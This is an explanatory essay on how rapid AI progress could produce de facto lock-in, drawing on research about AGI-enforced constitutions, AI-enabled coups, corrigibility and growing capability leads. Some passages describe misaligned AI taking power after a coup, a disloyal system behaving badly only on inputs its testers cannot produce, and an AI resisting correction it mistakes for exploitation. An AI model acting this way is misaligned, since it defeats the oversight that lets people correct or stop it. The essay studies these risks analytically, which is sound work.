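# Rapid AI Capability Gain as a Source of De Facto Lock-In

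## The claim and the ideas it rests on

De facto lock-in is a lasting narrowing of the world's possible futures that happens without anyone deciding on or announcing a permanent arrangement. The idea is part of a wider debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. AGI might bring great wealth and knowledge, but it might also give people the technical means to make a government, a set of rules or a moral outlook last far longer than any has so far. The claim at issue is that rapid gains in AI capability cause lock-in by themselves, or at least make it more likely.

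If that is right, it undermines the attractive plan of taking AI's benefits quickly while leaving irreversible decisions until people know more and have better AI to advise them. Such decisions include what constitution AI-run institutions should follow, who may own the resources of space, and what rights AI systems should have. We can call this plan "separation" because it separates developing AI from making irreversible commitments.

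Hardly anyone defends separation in so bare a form, but parts of it are easy to find. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes delaying the large-scale settlement of space and attaching expiry dates to major new laws and institutions, especially where people do not yet have the wisdom to choose well. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, proposes that democratic governments avoid overregulating now while they build the capacity to regulate competently later. *Which questions can't we punt?*, published in February 2026, advises researchers to assume by default that work on space governance or AI welfare can wait until AI is able to help with it. This proposal concerns research time rather than legislation, but it relies on the same assumption that the questions will still be open later. Anthropic, the company that makes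 the Claude models, describes its decision to build potentially dangerous AI as a calculated bet, and says humanity can get some things wrong so long as it avoids "irrecoverable mistakes".

All of them want to protect option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a society must choose between two constitutions, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and nobody can yet tell which is better. Choosing now yields 50 on average, while choosing after people have learned which is better yields 100, so keeping the choice open is worth 50, minus any losses from waiting. But if there is a probability *q* that the worse constitution becomes locked in during the wait, waiting yields 100(1 − *q*) on average, which beats choosing now only if *q* is below one half. Separation makes sense if *q* is small and people can keep it small. The claim about de facto lock-in is,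 in effect, that *q* rises with the speed of AI progress.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a narrowing of possible outcomes. An important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will finally turn out, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Unlike the everyday meaning of "locked in", this definition doesn't require anyone to be trapped. Human extinction meets it, and so does a case in which independent groups send waves of colonists into space in different directions, making global coordination permanently infeasible and ruling out the futures that depend on it.

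Finnveden and colleagues use probability here to mean the forecast of an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still treats things like the weather as random. A person's present guess is separate from this forecast, so being 50 per cent sure that an institution is very stable is different from thinking that it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had defined lock-in by whether key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues dropped this wording because it leaves unclear who must be unable to make the change. An AI system built to dislike a certain change, for example, may be perfectly able to make it. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly makes today's best guess permanent from a society that has reflected for so long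 that it is unlikely to change its mind. Their definition therefore does not imply that lock-in is bad, and they think that some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth making permanent.

MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows but finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that change is impossible. In the cases that worry him most, powerful people shape society in a certain way and continue to do so indefinitely, even though they could change their views at any time and alter everything.

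MacAskill prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, which an effect has if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good one should expect the future to be. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The outcome could matter for as long as there is a civilisation, even if either country's system of government changes beyond recognition in the following centuries and no particular arrangement persists. MacAskill sees no sharp line between persistent path-dependence and lock-in, which is a high degree of path-dependence.

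Entrenchment is weaker than either. It means that a holder of power becomes harder to remove, for any length of time. A party that redraws electoral districts to win the next two elections has entrenched itself but has not locked anything in. The distinction matters for the evidence because people can observe at most entrenchment today, and inferring lock-in from it requires a further argument.

### Lock-in that nobody decides on

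A small firm that signs a ten-year contract for its accounting software makes an explicit commitment. Somebody can object at a meeting before the signing, and the commitment ends when the contract does. Another firm tries a free program for a single project. The staff get used to it, add invoices and then customer records, and someone writes a few scripts that depend on it. Ten years later, the firm has never decided to keep the program and is free to leave at any time, but switching would cost more than anyone will ever propose to spend.

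A default also applies until the decisions that separation defers are made. If states put off deciding who owns space, the likely rule in the meantime is that whoever claims territory first keeps it. MacAskill suspects that star systems are easier to defend than to seize. If so, their first distribution could last simply because nobody can overturn it.

Putting off the question of AI rights leaves AI systems as the property of their makers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that those makers will have commercial reasons to train their systems to prefer servitude, or to deny that they matter morally. When a legislature does take up the question, its main evidence will be the statements of AI systems trained by companies with a stake in the answer.

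A constitution for AI may be the hardest of the three to postpone. Whoever builds superintelligence has to align it with something, so they have to settle whose instructions it follows when instructions conflict. MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay on improving the future that the obvious answer is the project's own governing board, and a project in that position might grow into something like a world government without any founding convention.

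Lock-in of this kind can happen gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that at first secures only a few decades of stability, secures more as the technology improves, and fills in its values as its members grow surer of them, with no sharp point at which the values become fixed. MacAskill calls the runaway version "lock-in escape velocity". In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* he imagines a world government that is confident of ten years in power, uses them to secure twenty more, and uses those to secure forty. The point of no return could then come before the technology for permanent lock-in exists, and without anyone having a long-term plan. So far this is only a possibility. The government must use each period in power to secure a longer one, which past governments have rarely managed for long. A reader replying to the post also noted that the example holds the rulers' motives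 constant.

### The argument in four steps

No single work appears to state the argument whole. The parts come mostly from Finnveden and colleagues and from MacAskill, whose *Persistent Path-Dependence* is the nearest thing to a full statement. Assembled, they run like this:

1. The AI capabilities that deliver the benefits are largely the same ones that let people entrench power, rules or values.
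2. Once entrenchment is possible, someone will use it on purpose, or a society will drift into it.
3. Speed leaves less time to build safeguards and enlarges the advantage of whoever is ahead.
4. So fast AI development closes options without any decision to close them.

The overlap in step 1 is easiest to see in labour. If AI could do any job as well and as cheaply as a person, it would make everyone rich, but it would also let a ruler manage without the soldiers, clerks and police officers who can refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse give other examples. Surveillance that finds bioterrorists can also be used to find dissidents, and an AI system that enforces a treaty between two distrustful rivals could go on enforcing it after both regret it.

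This step could fail if "largely" is wrong. A tool that finds drug candidates does little for a dictator, and if most of the benefits came from tools like that, people could have them and leave the rest. So it matters how much of the value depends on general systems that can replace people, and whether the governments that already use AI to hold power use ordinary commercial products or special ones. There may also be time to act after AGI exists. Finnveden and colleagues do not argue that very stable institutions would be feasible immediately, since the stabilising features could take further work.

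MacAskill supports step 2, which is a claim about people, mainly by pointing to how common attempts to hold on to power have been. He also describes some new motives. Rulers who expect to live indefinitely have selfish reasons to want permanence, and even decent people may think it reckless to leave the future open to the next fascist movement. Finnveden and colleagues argue more abstractly that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually end up in one. If that chance is 1 per cent and the society can't leave the state once it enters, the chance that it is still outside is 37 per cent after one century and under 1 per cent after five.

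The chance need not stay fixed, but they answer that if it ever fell permanently to almost nothing, some stabilising would already have taken place. That seems right, but it gives no reason for urgency, because the argument applies to a slow world as much as to a fast one. It also doesn't show whether the stable state is a bad one. They concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal its founders could not later change, and that getting rivals to agree looks like a much bigger obstacle than expense. History is more relevant to this step than engineering, especially cases in which people who gained a new means of control accepted limits on it or gave it up.

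The argument depends on speed only at step 3. Parliaments and courts do not speed up when laboratories do, and when growth is accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse make both points, but say they do not think fast progress is worse than progress at the usual rate, only that it poses problems of its own. The open questions are whether safeguards can speed up too, with AI drafting the rules and checking compliance, and whether leads in AI really widen or followers catch up by copying.

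Step 4 follows if the other steps hold, but it can also be tested directly by looking for options that disappeared without a decision and checking whether they stayed gone. Examples of such disappearances are much easier to find than evidence that they last. No institution has been observed for a million years, so the persistence part of the conclusion will have to rest on reasoning about mechanisms.

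MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to attacking separation directly when they answer people who would leave every problem except alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) to a future superintelligence. Those people argue that an aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems, while a misaligned one would take over and make them irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence would not restore the balance, because the winners would control it. Some bargains are also possible only before anyone has won. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some other problems, such as nanotechnology,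 can wait. On their account, a problem can be deferred if its solutions will still be available later, and the task is to identify which problems meet that condition.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The four steps can support a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that fast AI development brings irreversibility whatever people decide about commitments. The weak claim is that it makes irreversibility more likely unless particular safeguards are in place first. In the earlier sum, the strong claim means that *q* is close to 1 and nobody can lower it, while the weak claim means that *q* rises with speed but safeguards can reduce it. A single workable safeguard would refute the strong claim. A critic of the weak claim would have to show that speed makes no difference, or that slow development has equal dangers of its own.

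Neither of the main sources makes the strong claim. Finnveden and colleagues argue that extreme stability would be feasible but mostly do not address how likely it is. MacAskill, in the Forethought essay on path-dependence, says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, not the output of a model. His proposals for expiry dates and limits on claims in space would be pointless if the strong claim were true. But he also proposes slowing the intelligence explosion, the sharp acceleration expected once AI does most AI research, so he does not seem to think late commitment would be enough on its own.

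The weak claim also has a problem, because it fits any outcome unless someone names the safeguards in advance. A defender could say that the safeguards were present wherever options stayed open and that something was missing wherever they closed. As safeguards, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. In his own list, MacAskill adds AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and armed forces that buy their AI from more than one supplier. A fair test would fix such a list beforehand and compare fast development with slower development under the same safeguards.

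## How AI's useful capabilities could make an arrangement permanent

The overlap in step 1 between useful and entrenching capabilities would matter little if AI couldn't make an arrangement permanent. The history of human government suggests that permanence is hard to achieve, because rulers die, officials disobey, judges reinterpret old texts, and foreign armies invade. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that AI could remove these limits, and MacAskill's account of permanence builds on it.

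Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They do not assume superintelligence, and they suspect that something short of AGI might be enough. They claim that, with AGI, people could store a detailed specification of values without losing any of it and, with enough investment, build AI-run institutions that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them. They also claim that such an institution could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, which is a demanding condition.

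### Storing values without error

A written constitution gives little guidance on cases its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technology creates, because they did not record enough of their views. With AGI, founders could store a mind instead of a text. It might be an emulation of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that has spent a long time questioning the founders about difficult cases. Centuries later, people could start it up, describe a new dilemma and ask for a ruling.

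Digital storage could keep such a mind intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value wherever they differ. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at a given place, a majority of three is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Running a mind is harder than storing it because one error can corrupt every later step, but several machines can run each step and pass on the most common answer. The total work for a computation of *w* steps then grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the redundancy needed per step.

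These calculations assume that errors are independent. A fire in a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. This is ordinary engineering, and it is hard to see a serious objection to it. But storage alone does not entrench an arrangement, since archives hold plenty of legible constitutions that nobody obeys.

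### Keeping an institution loyal

Something has to carry out the stored values, so the case for lock-in by AI depends on alignment. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but they argue that the problem would be easier for people who wanted lock-in than it is for AI companies. Human-level systems would be enough for their purpose. A dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own would not have to be competitive and it could use slow and expensive methods to check them. The founders might also settle for an AI that mostly shares their values, since the alternative is a succession of imperfect human successors.

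If alignment turns out to be too hard, they think misaligned AI systems will likely end up ruling the world, which would be a different kind of lock-in.

Even a well-aligned system might drift. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning could change its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in people. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because the change comes from the program running correctly. One proposed remedy is to design the institution so that drift in individual systems doesn't matter much. For hard decisions, the institution restarts the original version, which has had no chance to drift. Describing the case to that version might sway it, so the institution starts many copies, gives them the evidence in different orders and lets them debate the case. It resets systems doing routine work to a tested state as often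 as possible, and has copies that have seen less of the world supervise them. If AI systems can suffer, this resetting and testing might be a serious wrong, but that would not deter an unscrupulous founder.

Testing has a known gap because a disloyal system could behave badly only on an input its testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to recognise but practically impossible to find. To close the gap, the institution would have to supervise the system whenever such an input appeared, or inspect its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough. To support this, they estimate that a human-level model could analyse all its own components for a cost within a couple of orders of magnitude of its training cost, though they say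 the numbers are made up.

As a last resort, an institution could avoid new ideas altogether. It could stop philosophical enquiry, and even halt technological progress, so that it never faced a case its values could not settle. That makes permanence easier to achieve, but it sacrifices growth and discovery, which are much of what people want from AI. Nobody would drift into stopping enquiry this way while pursuing those benefits, so the possibility gives little support to step 1. But if serious moral reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could hold on to very different values.

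### Preventing disruption

Natural disasters would be a modest threat to a loyal institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity or permanently collapsing civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have little better than a one-in-three chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run institution should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust and killing crops, and machines don't need food and can run on nuclear power.

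People who want to overthrow the institution are a harder problem. In principle, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person, and Finnveden and colleagues say the cost would not be insurmountable. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's, cost about $10 an hour. Running them continuously would cost nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched, or about $700 trillion for eight billion people, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and ten years at those rates would cut the cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. Whether total surveillance is affordable therefore depends heavily on further price falls and on AI making the world much richer, both of which Finnveden and colleagues assume.

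Much less might be enough. On their account, the institution would need to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not yet control. It might also have to suppress ideas that could unsettle its own AI systems, though they think this unlikely. They are most doubtful about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than the institution, though it probably wouldn't meet them for billions of years.

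They call the arguments about storage and disruption solid, and are less sure about loyalty. They know of no credible objection to the claim that loyalty could be completely stable, but cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

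They explicitly do not claim that the future depends heavily on choices made today, since most people might end up with similar ideas about what is good. They also do not claim that stability would take great effort, since the world's values might settle by default if all major technologies had been invented, people no longer died of old age, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and AI systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their goals. They call this combination "not very unlikely". This scenario is the part of their paper closest to de facto lock-in, because no one in it has to want permanence, but they give it only a few lines.

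### A constitution enforced by AGI

MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought turns this argument into a concrete example. He imagines a single dominant power, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely. It would proceed like this:

1. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
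2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country directly, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, block attempts to build robots that don't, and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places.
4. As the enforcing systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals.

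MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

One weak point is that the original has to judge successors that may be smarter than it is. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using many testers and making each new system only slightly more capable than they are, or never improving the systems at all. The first option needs a long series of hand-overs to go right, and the second means giving up further progress in AI.

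A permanent constitution could still include elections and a procedure for amendment. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that resists every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as change through voting or moral reflection, could be good. But today's constitutions also change in ways their drafters never approved. Courts read old words in new senses, police stop enforcing unpopular laws, and sometimes people break rules until the rules are abandoned. An AGI that enforced the founders' meaning would prevent such changes, leaving the amendment procedure as the only way to change the constitution. If the founders had given AI systems no vote and had reserved amendment to voters, AI systems could never gain a vote without the consent of people who might lose by it.

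MacAskill notes that a single country could carry out the same scheme at home, without a world power, and that the result might last if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of global power. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty, provided each could verify that all the other's military and police AI was aligned with the treaty. Verification would take far better methods of reading an AI system's internal workings than exist now. He thinks some of these treaties would appeal to both sides because they would avoid the waste of war, though they would not have to last forever.

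### Longer lives, designed minds and settled stars

Most of the other mechanisms on MacAskill's list remove a source of change that past rulers could not control, the most familiar being death. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close AI imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could persist indefinitely.

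Longer life alone would do much less to make a dictatorship permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age, presumably because most lose power for other reasons first. The Stalin example is alarming mainly because the copies solve the problem of disloyal subordinates, which longer life would not solve.

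Designed preferences may be more important, because they can make an arrangement permanent without a dictator. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely approve of the regime, and would not need to spy on them. But MacAskill also considers a free society in which no one has sinister aims. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and younger ones take up better views. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on newcomers whose values their elders have not fully determined. Thousands of companies and parents could each give the minds they create decent, conventional values, and together remove one of the ways those values improve. This is de facto lock-in in the full sense, provided that training can fix values firmly, which experiments can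 partly test.

People might also lock in their own values. If they could control their minds precisely, religious believers could make themselves unable to doubt, and party members could make their loyalty permanent. Social pressure might push others to do the same to prove that they hold acceptable views. Some of the chosen values would include a desire to keep them, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to go on wishing it. One person doing this would make little difference to the world, and MacAskill worries mainly about people who would also hold power for a very long time.

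The defence of star systems could make an arrangement permanent without control over anybody's mind. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. If settled systems turn out to be easier to defend than to seize, even an orderly auction of star systems could have permanent effects, because it would favour whoever was richest at the time. Later sales and gifts could change the pattern of ownership, but only from that starting point.

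This argument depends on defenders keeping the advantage. On Earth they have never kept it for long, and new weapons eventually overcame both castles and trenches. MacAskill answers that a civilisation that has invented everything will face no new weapons, but this helps only if defence is ahead when invention stops. Strong defence would also make it hard for any central ruler to govern other star systems, so they would more likely be divided permanently among many owners. That division could lock in the effects of an unfair start even with nobody in charge.

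### Loyal AI and the need for human cooperation

These mechanisms reach far into the future, but they would begin with somebody holding ordinary political power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group might get that power. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that robots can fully replace soldiers.

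Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out instructions, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups. AI officials and soldiers that obeyed only the ruler would remove that check. Strikes would lose their force, and after a coup the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

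Davidson and colleagues add that a coup would not require a fully automated army. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. These cases show that a small force can seize power, but they don't show that it could keep power permanently. To support that claim, Davidson and colleagues rely on the feasibility argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, and they acknowledge that other states could prevent lock-in if the plotters controlled only one country.

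A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and then hand it over to them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, writing that if the systems were secretly misaligned, a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. This risk gives a would-be dictator good reason to hesitate, but for everyone else it affects who ends up in control more than whether those in control can be removed.

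### Why obedience cuts both ways

One way to avoid lock-in is to build AI that people can always correct by changing its goals, retraining it or shutting it down. Researchers call this property corrigibility. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making it the only goal of AI systems, partly because human values are too complex to specify. If the makers of a corrigible system get something wrong, they or their successors can correct it.

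An AI that accepts any correction from the people in charge will also accept a bad one. A president can use the same channel to fix a faulty instruction and to order the arrest of the legislature. Building the AI to refuse such orders removes that danger but creates another, because somebody has to decide in advance what it will refuse, and later generations may be unable to change the list. The AGI in MacAskill's example is an extreme case, since it follows the founders' text perfectly and so refuses anyone later who wants something else.

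Another LessWrong post, *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, proposes that AI should accept correction of mistakes in its training but refuse when the people in charge exploit it for their own ends, as a good employee refuses to falsify the accounts. This works if the AI can tell correction from exploitation. An AI with badly specified values might mistake an honest attempt to repair it for exploitation, and resist when it most needs correction.

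Requiring AI to follow the law helps, but Davidson and colleagues show that it leaves many questions unresolved. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is, and someone may give the AI false information about events. If the AI interpreted its rules according to their author's intent, the author would have hidden power over everyone else. If it always deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup, and if it relied on its own reading of the text, it might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson and colleagues don't claim to have a solution, and recommend testing the rules and the systems on as many strange cases as possible.

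One of their proposals does partly separate the power to correct an AI from the power to abuse it. They want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that works independently of anything the AI has learned. The power to stop a system is smaller than the power to direct it, and an AI can refuse to help with a coup without resisting shutdown. But whoever held the switch could disable the forces that might oppose a coup, so several independent bodies would have to share control of it, for instance through separate switches for separate parts of the force.

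Companies already have to choose how their systems should balance these demands. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) describe a debate over whether AI should be "obedient" or "ethical", and argue that it deserves far more attention than it gets. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that only a few people make these choices, even at the leading companies. Their decisions, which nobody else will have voted on, are easy to revise for now but will become harder to revise if governments and armies come to depend on the systems.

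### Where benefit and entrenchment share a capability

The overlap that step 1 relies on is closer for some benefits than for others.

| Benefit | Entrenching use | How far the capability is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research into medicine, energy and materials | Weapons research with no staff who might object; hidden loyalties built into the next AI systems | The same for general AI researchers; specialised scientific tools only resemble them |
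| Reliable assistants | Officials and soldiers who obey one person | The same skill at carrying out instructions; willingness to obey unlawful orders is a separate trait |
| Crime prevention | Finding and stopping political opponents | The same; only the choice of target differs |
| Longer healthy life | Rulers who never need a successor | The same medicine, but it does not keep anyone in office; copying a mind is a different technology |
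| Treaty verification | A treaty that nobody can ever leave | Partly the same; checking compliance requires inspection, while permanence also requires armed enforcement |

Beneficial and harmful uses are hardest to separate in crime prevention, because only laws and access controls stop the people who run a surveillance system from using it against dissidents. They are nearly as hard to separate in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes potential gains such as much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone a billionaire's lifestyle, but these gains come from AI that can substitute for human researchers in general. Such AI can also work on weapons, unless its makers train it to refuse or other people control what it works on.

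Treaties leave more room for temporary arrangements. *AI character is a big deal*, a version of MacAskill and Davidson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two rival countries whose AI systems follow a constitution that both countries negotiated and can verify. Each country knows what the other's AI will refuse to do, so the weaker one need not fear that the stronger will depose it. The arrangement could expire after ten years, and inspectors could keep checking compliance without having any power to punish violations.

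Step 1 therefore holds with a qualification. General AI labour and surveillance serve both purposes, but several of the entrenching uses also need something else, such as sole command of the system, an office without term limits or a robot army. AI makes these more powerful, but people still have to create them or fail to prevent them.

Even if a dominant institution could make itself permanent if it wanted to, lock-in would not necessarily follow, because such an institution may never arise or may not want to last. The argument that permanence is feasible also does not depend on how fast AI develops. A constitution enforced by AGI would work the same way whether AGI arrived after five years of frantic competition or a century of careful research. If fast development makes lock-in more likely, it must do so by changing who gets these capabilities first or what obstacles they face when they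 do.

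## How speed could close options without a decision

Fast progress could leave courts and legislatures behind, and it could widen the gap between whoever is ahead and everyone else.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On trends up to early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability fell about 10-fold a year, and the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together, those trends could increase the number of AI workers 25-fold each year. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI contributes little of it. But if people and AI each contributed one unit, a year later people would contribute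 1.04 units and AI 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26.

These trends cannot continue forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply, and that better algorithms could add a further 1,000-fold. Together, spread over a decade, these gains come to about 5-fold a year. That is at most half the recent pace, but still far faster than human research has ever grown.

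In one thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The real crisis lasted thirteen days, and Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a course chosen within twenty-four hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

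Rapid AI progress could speed up technology, but people would not think, talk or vote any faster. If they did speed up too, by the same factor, the same history would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Many institutions also follow a fixed calendar. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of technological change, as much as occurred between 1961 and 2001. AI could shorten some delays by doing ordinary work such as reading submissions, drafting clauses and checking treaties for loopholes. Other delays exist because time has to pass. Voters judge a government after living under it, and courts mostly hear cases after somebody has suffered harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers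 to help a good deal, but think that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace, and that learning by trial and error over a lifetime would be too slow.

They also expect technologies to speed up unequally. Progress would be fastest where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Hacking tools and software for sorting through surveillance footage need few slow experiments, while a new medicine needs trials that can last for years. Some means of entrenching power could therefore arrive before new medicines, one of the main benefits people want from AI.

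### How speed enlarges a lead

Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or a factor of about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, or a factor of 64. "Capability" here has to mean something countable, such as the number of AI researchers of a given quality that a company can run.

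The capability gap between a leader and its rival widens while growth is speeding up, because the leader reaches the fast period first. Suppose the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival on 1 January, when it switches from yearly to monthly doubling. By 1 July it has doubled six times, while the rival has only just reached the leader's January level, so the leader is now 64 times as capable. Once both are doubling monthly, the ratio stays at 64. If growth slows again, the leader slows first and the rival closes most of the gap, so the advantage may last only months.

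In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects growth to keep accelerating during an intelligence explosion. He thinks even a small lead could soon give one country or alliance a decisive advantage, and that whichever got it would probably act to protect it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about companies. Recursive self-improvement means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. If the acceleration is strong, they warn, a fairly small gap in technical skill between companies could lead to a large gap in their power over the world.

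They add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary spike in *de facto* power, meaning the power they have in practice regardless of the law, which they could use to capture institutions. They make this point in a single sentence of their discussion, and none of their models produces it. It does explain how a brief lead could have lasting effects. A governing party that had far better AI than its opponents for one year could use that time to rewrite electoral rules and appoint loyal judges, and both would remain in place after the opponents caught up.

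The 64-fold gap depends on the follower working alone, which companies rarely do. A rival can copy published methods or hire the leader's staff. If it steals the leader's model weights, it can catch up in a day. The leader also needs enough chips to run 64 times as many AI researchers, and both companies may depend on the same chip suppliers, which have good commercial reasons to sell to more than one customer. Returns may also diminish. If discoveries increase only with the square root of research effort, 64 times the effort yields eight times the discoveries.

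A leader can limit imitation somewhat by keeping secrets. When METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company apparently thinks that rivals could imitate its work and that secrecy can slow them down.

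Some recent evidence bears on how long leads last. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong comment thread begun that year and still in use, compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, which put the company ahead for a while. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, caught up and took the lead. So doubling its rate of improvement for roughly a year didn't keep OpenAI ahead. This is a mild test, since the speed-up was only twofold and OpenAI had no means of stopping its rival. A government with a larger lead might have such means.

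### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's world government uses ten secure years to arrange twenty more, and then forty. Whether this works depends on how its risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. In the simplest case, the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, and the government will eventually lose power. Its chance of surviving is 35 per cent over ten periods and 0.5 per cent over fifty.

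If a government's risk of losing power halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, its chance of surviving every period is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which approaches about 0.81. The government therefore has about an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever. Once it has survived five periods, its chance of ruling for ever is above 99 per cent.

A government can last for ever only if its risks of collapse in each period add up to a finite total. Even a steadily falling risk can break this condition. If the risk is 10 per cent divided by the number of the period (10 per cent, then 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the government has a 47 per cent chance of lasting a thousand periods but will still fall eventually. A small risk that never goes away also breaks the condition, so the government will eventually collapse if a hidden flaw in its AI guards adds a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse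 in each period.

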